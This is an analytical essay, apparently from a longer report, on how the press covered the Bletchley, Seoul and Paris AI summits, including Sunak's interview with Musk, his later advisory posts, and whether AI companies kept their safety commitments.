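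The joke that Sunak was looking for work in Silicon Valley was in print before the interview reached the public. *When Rishi met Elon*, a spoof for the Independent (Moore, 2023), depicted the prime minister begging Musk for a job in California and hearing that the only vacancy was in Texas. The joke worked because readers already knew that Sunak had studied at Stanford and owned a home in Santa Monica, and that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had become a senior executive at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

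Labour also accused Sunak of angling for a job, and Peat quoted unnamed "insiders" who called the event "the most extravagant job interview in history". None of this was evidence about Sunak's plans. Moore had settled on that interpretation before Sunak asked his first question, and a polite host would have behaved much like a hopeful job applicant.

Sunak had talked a lot about how good his policies were, but the New Statesman's reporter at Lancaster House suspected that he was trying to keep the job he had rather than get a new one. New research from King's College London had found that 40 per cent of Conservative voters who had backed Brexit now called themselves "anti-woke". Musk shared their dislikes and owned a platform on which he could promote them, so Sunak might have wanted his support in the way earlier prime ministers had wanted Rupert Murdoch's. This explanation is also a guess,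 but it accounts for the choice of Musk, who was more obviously useful to a politician in need of an audience than to a future executive.

Whether or not Sunak wanted the rumoured job, Gill thought the idea that it might suit a former prime minister perhaps showed a shift in the standing of Britain and its political establishment.

### Mockery from the right, praise from the critics

The interview drew ridicule even from The Spectator, which might have been expected to defend a Conservative prime minister. In *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, Gray found the conversation "essentially banal" and asked whether it amounted to leadership when most people only wanted to see a doctor. The magazine's sketch writer, whose piece also ran in the Australian edition, wondered why a prime minister was asking a foreign billionaire what the British government should do. Three Spectator articles cannot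 represent the whole Conservative press, but they show that the ridicule did not come only from the left.

Many of the same publications treated the summit more generously than the interview. The New European said in *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* that the prime minister had been having "a pretty good few days" until he met Musk. The Independent had published Moore's spoof and another column headed *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe*, but it also ran a defence, *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*. The columnist argued that Britain had brought senior American and Chinese representatives together after many people had predicted failure. Every independent specialist the columnist could find had called the declaration worthwhile, often with some surprise.

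Gill reached a similar verdict. Sunak had obtained the testing agreement, a permanent safety institute, an international scientific report and a promise of further summits, which Gill considered close to the best outcome that had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But Gill doubted that voters would notice and thought British influence over AI might already have peaked.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, drew the clearest distinction between the interview and the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin called the interview a "silly decision" that would give satirists material for years, but he thought the summit was a very good idea that the government had carried out well. One columnist had dismissed the whole meeting as a "vanity jamboree". Martin accepted the word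 "jamboree" but didn't think the meeting was pointless, because the realistic alternative was no summit. A later Guardian article also called it a success.

Much of the coverage was scornful, which the Independent's columnist put down to Britain having entered a period when "the government can do no right". Martin also blamed the mood, and imagined the fanfare if Tony Blair had held a similar event in 1998. The same facts could have supported a more flattering story. Many journalists wrote that President Biden had "upstaged" Sunak by issuing an order on AI just before the summit, but Martin suggested that the summit might have pushed the Americans to act, though Hayward thought the United States was moving towards regulation anyway.

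The national mood explains better than party bias why the Spectator joined in. But it doesn't excuse Sunak for the interview, which his defenders also disliked. He gave journalists who were tired of his government an easy way to write about AI without having to explain the technology.

### The jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. In October 2025, while still a member of Parliament, he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. People could now say that the job-interview jokes had come true.

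Former ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, an official watchdog, for advice before taking such posts. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions in office. Sunak had never met the company alone as prime minister, and told the committee that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He would advise the company internally on strategy, have no contact with the British government, and donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

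The committee still worried that a former prime minister could appear to offer "unfair access and influence" during an intense debate over regulation. It barred Sunak from lobbying the government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office. Hersey (2025) led with these worries in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex.

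Microsoft's connection to Sunak's government was closer. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his later job there records that Sunak announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain in November 2023. The letter's more detailed annex places the announcement at the Global Investment Summit. Another passage places it at the AI Safety Summit, a separate event that month, which would mean he used Bletchley to celebrate a deal with a future employer. The committee found no decision that he appeared to have taken in anticipation of the role, and pointed out that his government had also passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft.

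These findings count against a bargain, but they do not fully answer the suspicion. The committee relied on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it. It looked for decisions that favoured a particular company, and a prime minister can make himself attractive to a whole industry without making any such decision.

Sunak's own account makes the relationship look closer than the letters do. In May 2026 he appeared on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of a podcast presented by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the idea for the summit came from a meeting in Downing Street with the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that governments needed to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." The meeting was presumably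 the May 2023 roundtable that appears in the Anthropic letter as evidence of how little he had dealt with the company.

The head of a company that later employed Sunak had helped persuade him to hold the summit. A prime minister can properly listen to people who know about a danger. Still, the episode fits the complaint of "capture" from Amba Kak and Connor Leahy better than it fits the job-interview joke, because it concerns the companies' influence on the government's thinking in 2023, not a favour to Sunak in 2025.

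Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also went to Anthropic in 2025. Another of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letters* sets out the approval and its conditions. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise Bletchley, announced a job at Anthropic on 2 September 2026 while he was chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Officials had agreed safeguards in August, including a promise that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The science minister told a parliamentary committee that Clifford decided on 6 September to step down as chair of ARIA (McDonald, 2026).

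In a letter headed *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee described Clifford's job at Anthropic as a "global lobbying role" and asked how the department had approved his combining it with the ARIA post. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), in The Next Web, carried a photograph of a sign from the Bletchley summit.

The 2023 jokes that Sunak was interviewing for a job therefore roughly predicted where he would work, but he took two part-time advisory posts, neither of them with Musk, and said he would not keep the money. There is still almost no evidence that he held the summit or flattered Musk to get a job. The jokes were more useful as a warning about how easily people move between the British government and the companies it is supposed to oversee, and that warning looked stronger by September 2026 than it had in 2023.

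### Vanity or legacy?

The claim that Sunak organised the summit out of vanity was plausible, since both friendly and hostile writers thought he wanted a legacy. But a leader who wants to be remembered has a reason to create something that lasts, and several parts of Bletchley have lasted. Three other countries have since held summits. The institute Sunak launched, now called the AI Security Institute, has survived under two Labour prime ministers, and in November 2026 its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

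The testing agreement mattered too. Hardman had wondered in 2023 whether a voluntary promise would ever mean anything. By 2026 Anthropic was submitting its Mythos model to the institute, according to *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), an interview for The House, a magazine about Parliament. This is evidence that the arrangement can work when a company cooperates, but Britain still has no law that would compel an unwilling one to take part.

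Journalists wrote more respectfully about Sunak and AI after he left office. In July 2024 the American outlet GZERO Media called Bletchley his "crowning moment" in *From Sunak to Starmer*, a review of his record. Elliott wrote that Sunak had "emerged with something of a legacy", but in the same article described him as a man paid "to keep the regulators at bay". That description was harsh, since the job's official terms prohibited lobbying the British government.

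Sunak has worked on this reputation himself. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the host introduced him as the force behind Bletchley, and a transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026) records him saying that the "Bletchley vision" was becoming a reality. He recalled that the first summit "began with safety", but spent most of the speech on farming, health and education. He said that countries that "adopt, adopt, adopt" would gain the most from AI. This advice suited the two AI companies that were paying him, but it was also consistent with his record as prime minister, when he opposed hasty regulation and courted AI companies.

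The podcast with Smith was friendlier still, with a technology executive this time asking the politician gentle questions and letting him answer at length. Sunak said that officials had doubted he could arrange a global summit in six months, and that inviting China had been harder than leaving it out. He thought both decisions had aged well. When he praised Anthropic's caution over Mythos, he admitted, "I would say this, wouldn't I?" The institute's survival is better evidence that the summit was worthwhile than anything he said on the podcast.

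Sunak was more critical of himself in The House, where he told Elliott that he wished he had "spoken to the country more" about how AI would change people's lives and had offered more reassurance to those who were anxious about it. In November 2023, he had the British press's attention for an evening and used it to interview Elon Musk about his opinions.

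## Why did the Seoul summit get so little coverage?

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises from AI companies than Bletchley had, but got less attention. The most likely reason is that the meeting was short and partly online, and the hosts had mostly settled its results in advance. In Britain, Rishi Sunak also called a general election on the summit's second day.

### What the companies promised

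Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. One signatory, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese, although China did not join the leaders' declaration. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, contains eight numbered promises.

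Each company agreed to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks", a set of rules it writes for itself, by the next summit, in France. The framework must explain how the company will assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain which safeguards will keep risks below them and what the company will do if those safeguards fail. In the extreme case, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

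A company might, for instance, set a threshold at giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards and, if those did not work, keep the model off the market or stop developing it.

The companies kept a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and they may change their approach if they publish the reasons. Nobody can fine them for breaking their commitments. Still, a reporter can check whether a company has published a document by a deadline, and most of the Bletchley Declaration could not be checked that way.

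### How much less coverage was there?

Journalists were predicting a disappointing summit weeks before it began. *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (2024), a Reuters story that ran in the Deccan Herald on 29 April, cited Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said governments would struggle to go beyond what they had agreed at Bletchley. The day before the summit, a columnist for the British technology site UKTN predicted a "more muted affair" and mentioned the "curse of the sequel" in *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024).

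The harshest verdict came from the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker in the business magazine Fast Company, whose Middle East edition ran his article as *The global AI safety movement is already dead*. Writing nine months before the Paris summit, he took the shorter guest list as a sign that a united movement had "died before it even got started". The news site Semafor repeated the argument on 21 May under the heading "Size of Seoul summit shows diminishing interest in safety". It also cited the Bloomberg columnist Tyler Cowen, who agreed that the movement was dead but thought the practical work of making AI safer had just begun.

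The number of these verdicts makes them look like stronger evidence than they are. Semafor relied on Stokel-Walker's article for its claim about the summit's size, and the Reuters, UKTN and Fast Company pieces were all predictions. Igor Szpotakowski, an AI law researcher and one of Stokel-Walker's sources, expected "no major announcements from political leaders or companies", but the 16 companies then announced their commitments.

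Observers who wrote after the summit were milder. CSIS found that attendance was down and that news coverage was "a bit lower" than for Bletchley. TechInformed, a business technology site, wrote that it was "fair to say the event didn't generate the same enthusiasm". Neither counted articles, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The companies' promises did receive international coverage, including in Malaysia, where The Star published *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The most dramatic report, Sloan's *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (2024) in the American business magazine Fortune, presented the agreement as protection against "Terminator-style risks". The companies had agreed only to a policy of stopping work on a dangerous machine, whereas "kill switch" suggests a device for turning one off. Sloan explained this in the second paragraph,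 and pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight and did not define any thresholds. But the headline presented a document about corporate procedure with the same extinction framing that had helped to promote the Bletchley summit.

### A small meeting with few celebrities

The hosts planned Seoul as a smaller event than Bletchley. CSIS calls it a "mini summit" and thinks lower coverage was to be expected. The modest turnout does not show that governments had lost interest in AI safety, since the next full-sized summit was already due in France.

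The complaint about missing leaders was partly wrong. Stokel-Walker reported that Canada would not send representatives, but the text published by the Australian government includes Canada among the ten countries whose leaders agreed the declaration. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* names Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister, among those who attended. Canada may have stayed away from the in-person sessions only. Many heads of government took part in the summit, but they met by video link, so photographers could not show them arriving together and reporters could not stop them in a corridor. The summit also had no equivalent of Musk's interview with Sunak, which had produced many articles in November.

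Seoul's smaller size probably mattered more than its place as the second summit. TechInformed suggested that a second summit "inevitably" attracts less notice than a first, and novelty must have helped Bletchley. But Paris and New Delhi were the third and fourth summits, and neither was obscure. Both were far larger than Seoul. Reader fatigue would not explain why the same week's news about OpenAI did so well. TechInformed quoted a software executive, Eleanor Lightbody, on "AI fatigue", but she was complaining about companies that exaggerate their use of AI.

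The companies' commitments received little separate attention, which the size of the meeting does not explain. Specialists disagreed about how important the commitments were. CSIS listed two main results of the summit, the growing number of government AI safety institutes and their plan to work together, and did not mention the commitments. Most of the people interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* also thought the institutes were the main achievement. By contrast, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic history of British AI policy, treats the commitments as the most significant result. A reporter who asked an expert for the main news from Seoul in May 2024 could easily have got an answer about scientific cooperation.

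### Too many documents

A Guardian reporter who attended the Seoul summit gave the best account of why it was hard to write about. In the technology newsletter *TechScape* (2024), the reporter counted six "agreements, pacts, pledges and statements" in less than 24 hours and admitted, "I'm confused, and I was there." The newsletter itself reflects that confusion, listing one statement of intent twice and crediting the leaders' declaration to eleven countries instead of ten. TechInformed mistakenly reported that support for the leaders' declaration had grown to 27 countries by the end of the week, when those countries had agreed to a separate statement by ministers.

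The two hosts were also promoting different agreements. British officials announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with a comment from Sunak and offered journalists in Seoul an interview with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. South Korea promoted the Seoul AI Business Pledge, in which 14 companies promised to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. The Guardian's reporter guessed that South Korea had wanted a second pledge because only two of its companies had signed the Frontier commitments, while six signed this one. The reporter thought the English-language press had "all but ignored" the pledge, though Computer Weekly mentioned it in passing.

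Officials had negotiated most of the agreements before the delegates arrived, so there was little suspense. The Guardian's reporter kept receiving press releases that bore "scant relationship" to what was happening in the room, and felt the event was "a summit that could have been an email". The reporter still defended it because a deadline and a stage had given everyone a reason to sign. That is a sensible defence, but a summit held mainly to get agreements finished beforehand leaves reporters little to report, which helps explain the thin coverage.

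Editors also had reason to be wary of another voluntary promise. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute access. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. Her colleague Matt Davies told Computer Weekly that companies had all the leverage in a voluntary system, "because they can simply decide to walk away".

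### The election and the trouble at OpenAI

On 22 May, while ministers were meeting in Seoul, Westminster was full of rumours about an early election. The Week's *UK general election speculation on overdrive as PM Sunak chairs Cabinet meet* (2024) reports that the foreign secretary cut short a visit to Albania and the defence secretary delayed a flight to a NATO meeting to attend cabinet. Photographs in *South Korea AI Summit*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, show Donelan, the technology secretary, speaking at the ministers' session in Seoul that day. Sunak announced the election in heavy rain while protesters played "Things Can Only Get Better", according to DW's *UK's Rishi Sunak calls general election for July 4* (2024).

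The timing was very bad for British coverage. The summit opened at eight in the evening in Seoul and finished within 24 hours, so it was over by about noon in London on the day Sunak announced the election. British newspapers had to prepare their reports of its conclusion while the election story was breaking. Political correspondents had covered Bletchley mainly as an episode in Sunak's career, and the election was a much bigger one.

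The election can explain only part of the low coverage, though. It had little effect on what editors outside Britain chose to print, and the companies had announced their promises the day before it was called. It also can't explain the gloomy articles that appeared before anyone knew the election date. It probably did cut short British coverage of the summit's second day and prevent much of the analysis that would normally have followed.

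News about OpenAI was the other big distraction. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, had left the week before, along with Jan Leike. The company then disbanded the team they had led, which worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) later quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 20 May, the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice that sounded very much like hers. A celebrity's dispute with a well-known company was easier to report than a framework for setting risk thresholds.

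The departures also gave journalists a reason to write about the summit. Semafor devoted one of the four parts of its Seoul report to OpenAI. Jamie Moles, a manager at the cyber security firm ExtraHop, told Computer Weekly that it was "a complete contradiction" for OpenAI to sign the commitments after closing the team. The communications firm SEC Newgate discussed the resignations together with an article in *Science*, in which 25 academics complained of slow progress since Bletchley. AI safety was in the news that week, but the conflict was at OpenAI in San Francisco.

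### The promises return to the news

The companies' promises attracted more critical reporting after the deadline for the frameworks passed. In February 2025, just after the Paris summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog, announced that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the agreement. Its press release (EIN Presswire, 2025) named Seoul and gave the correct year.

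News reports were less reliable about where the promises came from. In *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, Wiggers (2025) reported for the technology site TechCrunch that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. Wiggers wrote that the company had published its draft "in February at the AI Seoul Summit", but the Seoul summit was in May 2024, and the February 2025 summit was in Paris. *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, a post on the blog 512 Pixels, repeated the passage.

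Google received the closest scrutiny. It released the model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report how they tested a system. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) dated the Seoul summit to May 2024 and quoted from the commitments, so Fortune's readers could compare Google's promises with its conduct. But the article discussed Seoul only after two other sets of promises, one made at the White House and another connected with the G7, a group of rich democracies. Kevin Bankston, an expert quoted in the article, complained about those two and did not mention Seoul.

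In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises in an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI. TIME, which reported the letter first, referred to "an international AI summit" that Britain and South Korea had hosted in February 2024. It got the month wrong and included the word "Seoul" only in a statement from Google. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) gave the same wrong month on the same day, although Nolan had helped to write the correct account in April. The two reports may have taken the date from the same source. PauseAI did name Seoul on its campaign page, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

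Whether Google broke its word is less clear than that title suggests. The company had agreed to "publicly report" what its models could do, but the agreement set no deadline for individual models. According to TIME, Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and detailed test results on 28 April. Its silence about outside testing was closer to a breach, because the signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks. Google eventually told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it to the public.

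By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models. Ten of those 12 were original signatories. The six original signatories that had published nothing were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). xAI, the subject of the TechCrunch story, eventually published one. The version that xAI (2025) released on 30 December also states that it complies with a new California law on frontier AI.

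Publishing a framework can satisfy the promise without telling outsiders much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the language was too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. This vagueness makes it much easier for journalists to report that a company hasn't published a framework than that a company has broken a threshold it set.

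In 2026 critics shifted their attention from missing documents to companies that were not following their frameworks or were weakening them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that OpenAI's rules should have triggered extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that February, and listed the case under the heading "Evading the rules". In July the news site Axios reported on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the erosion of a "voluntary safety system created by AI labs". That description is partly right, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the summit, but it omits the role of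 the British and South Korean governments, which had persuaded the other companies to promise frameworks too.

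## Why was Paris reported as the end of the AI safety agenda?

Safety was a much smaller part of the Paris summit in February 2025 than of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the American vice president, JD Vance, announced the change in an easily quoted sentence. Many news reports that day focused on his attack on European regulation. The claim that AI safety had died in Paris came mainly from commentators and campaigners, some of whom were pleased about it.

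### The money came first

France presented the summit as an economic opportunity before it began. On 4 February, Fortune (2025) reported that the hosts were billing it as a "wake-up call" for Europe in the global AI race. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced on television that France would receive €109 billion of AI investment over the next few years. Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* quotes him calling this "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Donald Trump announced in January.

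Per person, the two sums are about equal, because the United States has roughly five times France's population. But the money Macron announced was private, and much of it was foreign. The Canadian firm Brookfield planned to invest €20 billion, and financing from the United Arab Emirates could reach €50 billion.

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors and company founders at the Grand Palais, where the summit took place. Trump's slogan for oil was "drill, baby, drill", and Macron replied that France had nuclear electricity to spare, so companies could "plug, baby, plug". He promised simpler rules, and said France would handle data centres the way it had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge and a firm deadline. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), does not mention safety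 or risk in either language he used. His audience of investors partly explains the omission, and he left regulation for the leaders' session the next day. Still, reporters had a good idea of the host's priorities before Vance spoke.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a more mixed speech. She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for European AI, with €150 billion from companies and investors and €50 billion from the EU, and promised to cut red tape. But *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* begins by calling the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", although France had dropped "safety" from the title. She also defended the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, and said that "safety is in the interest of business".

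Fortune (2025) led with the €200 billion and von der Leyen's insistence that "the AI race is far from over". *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by DFRLab, a research lab at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, concluded that competition had replaced safety as EU leaders' major focus. That is fair to Macron's speech but too strong for von der Leyen's. Editors had an ordinary reason to prefer the €200 billion, which was new, to her defence of an existing law.

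### Vance's forty seconds

Vance spoke on 11 February. In the first forty seconds of his *Remarks* (2025), he said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and had not come "to talk about AI safety", which he recalled as the name of an earlier summit.

The rest of the speech lasted about a quarter of an hour, and little of it was about safety. Vance's four main points were that the United States would keep its lead in AI and wanted to be other countries' preferred partner, that too much regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and that it would make American workers more productive instead of replacing them. He complained about European laws on online content and personal data, and warned governments against buying technology from authoritarian regimes, evidently meaning China. About seven minutes in, he said that nobody would win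 the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

The first reports emphasised different parts of Vance's speech, and none of those cited here announced the end of AI safety in its headline. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over the technology's future. Stancy's *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025), for Fox News, began with his warnings about ideological bias and foreign adversaries. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* also quoted the line about safety, but put his praise for AI in the headline. The most enthusiastic piece, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, came from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, and welcomed a "full-throated rejection" of European caution.

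Vance's speech got so much attention partly because he was the new US vice president. Reuters called it his first major international speech since taking office, and published a list of its key quotations with the safety line at the top. He also gave reporters a confrontation to cover by not staying to hear von der Leyen, who spoke immediately after him, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

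Vance's line about safety was also easy to report. Much of the other evidence that the agenda had changed consisted of things missing from Paris, such as a session on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and absences are hard to put in a headline. Vance named both the old subject and the new one in a single sentence, which reporters could use to sum up fifteen months of change for readers who had not followed the earlier summits.

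It also made the change look more American and more sudden than it was. France had renamed the summit nine months earlier. According to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the newsletter had leaked the summit's draft statement the week before, and experts had condemned it at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". So before Vance arrived, critics were already saying that Paris had abandoned safety.

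Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) gave him only a minor part in the story and found the same optimism throughout the Grand Palais. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and OpenAI executives said that leaders who met them in private cared more about attracting data centres than about safety. The executives were hardly neutral, and ministers who meet OpenAI probably want to discuss investment. The headline also overstated the contrast with Bletchley, where the host government had warned of "catastrophic harm" but Rishi Sunak had told people not to lose sleep over extinction.

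Vance ended by qualifying the famous line. "This doesn't mean that all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, adding that "focus matters". The wording comes from lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025) and may not be exact, because lmmx used a Mistral chatbot to correct the grammar, and the same version turns "pro-growth" policies into "pragmatic growth". Vance also compared AI with the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which was dangerous in the wrong hands. That comparison allows for misuse by an enemy, but not for an AI system that escapes everyone's control. He plainly thought safety was a poor subject for a summit, but he did not argue that governments should forget about it.

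### Who said that AI safety was dead?

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the dream of Bletchley "seems to be dead" and that the French and the Americans had met "to dance on its grave". He was referring to the dream that governments would coordinate through the summits to prevent AI from killing everyone.

Later in the post, even he rejected the idea that "all future international cooperation" was dead, and predicted that the companies' safety frameworks would be the summits' concrete legacy. He then reviewed three new frameworks, from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and found Microsoft's better than he had expected.

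Max Tegmark told the Financial Times that Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The philosopher and technology policy lecturer MacCarthy (2025) repeated the image with approval in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The two agreed about what had happened, but Tegmark was mourning an attempt to prevent extinction, while MacCarthy was pleased to see AI safety lose its influence.

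Other writers stopped short of declaring the agenda dead. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, put a question mark after "Au Revoir, global AI Safety" and wrote that nobody yet knew whether this was the "death knell" for international AI governance. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet borrowed a term from the history of AI, in which a "winter" is a period when interest and funding dry up. Such winters end, and the article lists signs of recovery, including a draft European code of practice for advanced models and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, which Campos and Touzet read as a possible defence of Bletchley's legacy.

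MLex labelled its verdict as comment. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, described a "stark downgrading" of those concerns, but said that the summits were still keeping the global conversation going. DFRLab wrote that "AI safety will continue to play a role". So the claims that the safety agenda was dead came mostly from a few opinionated writers. Fast Company had already pronounced the safety movement dead before the Seoul summit.

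The most widely repeated criticism, a milder one, came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called Paris a "missed opportunity". Transformer, CSIS and Mowshowitz all quoted the phrase. In his full statement, Amodei thanked the French government and asked the next summit to concentrate on three subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's risks, and its effects on the economy. The first has more in common with Vance's speech than with Bletchley. Articles that quoted only the phrase made Amodei sound like a straightforward defender of the safety agenda, but he also wanted democracies to win the AI race, which had helped to displace that agenda.

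### What the critics saw in Paris

The strongest evidence for reporting Paris as the end of the AI safety agenda was how the French hosts arranged the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk from the programme. Companies and researchers had to hold their own presentations on safety frameworks and security threats in hotels around Paris. Campos and Touzet wrote that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of the summit, had dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

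These details are better evidence of what happened to safety in Paris than Vance's line, because only the host can decide what goes in the main hall. They also show that the French government, whose view of regulation was very different from Vance's, had reached a similar conclusion about what the summit should discuss.

However, "excised" describes the official programme better than the whole week. CSIS counted around 100 side events over ten days, some about loss of human control, and found Yoshua Bengio at many of them. It asked whether AI safety had "really disappeared" and concluded that it had moved to the background, where a motivated group was still discussing it.

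Some journalists reported on that group. On the Thursday before the leaders met, Bengio warned of a possible "loss of control" over AI, and the Malaysian newspaper The Sun carried the story as *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. On the first day, Africanews reported in *Paris AI summit* (2025) that the summit "emphasizes the importance of developing safe artificial intelligence". Its source was Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, who was describing shared software to deal with problems such as hate speech and child sexual abuse material. This kind of safety had little to do with the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley, so reporters at the same summit could both write about "safety" and reach opposite conclusions.

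Many of the people who declared the safety agenda over had spent years working on catastrophic risk. They had an interest in sounding the alarm, but they were also the most likely to notice what was missing from the summit. Their judgement about the agenda they knew was reliable, but whether the summit had failed altogether depended on whether that agenda was the right one.

### The case for a correction

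eTrade for all, a United Nations-led partnership that helps developing countries with digital trade, published one of the most thorough defences of the Paris summit. It acknowledged that "mainstream media" had reported a diplomatic failure, but argued that they had misunderstood what was in fact a success. It said the summit had turned from "speculative long-term risks" to problems governments already faced, above all jobs, economic power and unequal access to technology.

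The article supports this with the wording of the Paris statement. The signatories called on governments to avoid "market concentration" and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They planned a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study the effects on employment. They declared that countries "must" own their transition strategies, and eTrade for all pointed out that diplomats usually write the weaker "should". They also supported the United Nations while it was under attack. None of this was welcome to the largest technology companies, so the article rejects the idea that Paris simply gave way to them.

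This argument is strong for countries that do not build frontier AI. A government in Africa or South-East Asia has little say over how OpenAI tests its next model, but it has to deal with what AI does to local jobs. A meeting of more than 100 countries that discussed only loss of control would have neglected the concerns of most of those attending. France's official themes were public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Reporters who compared this programme with Bletchley's were bound to find too little on safety, though they could also have faulted Bletchley for neglecting everything else on the Paris agenda.

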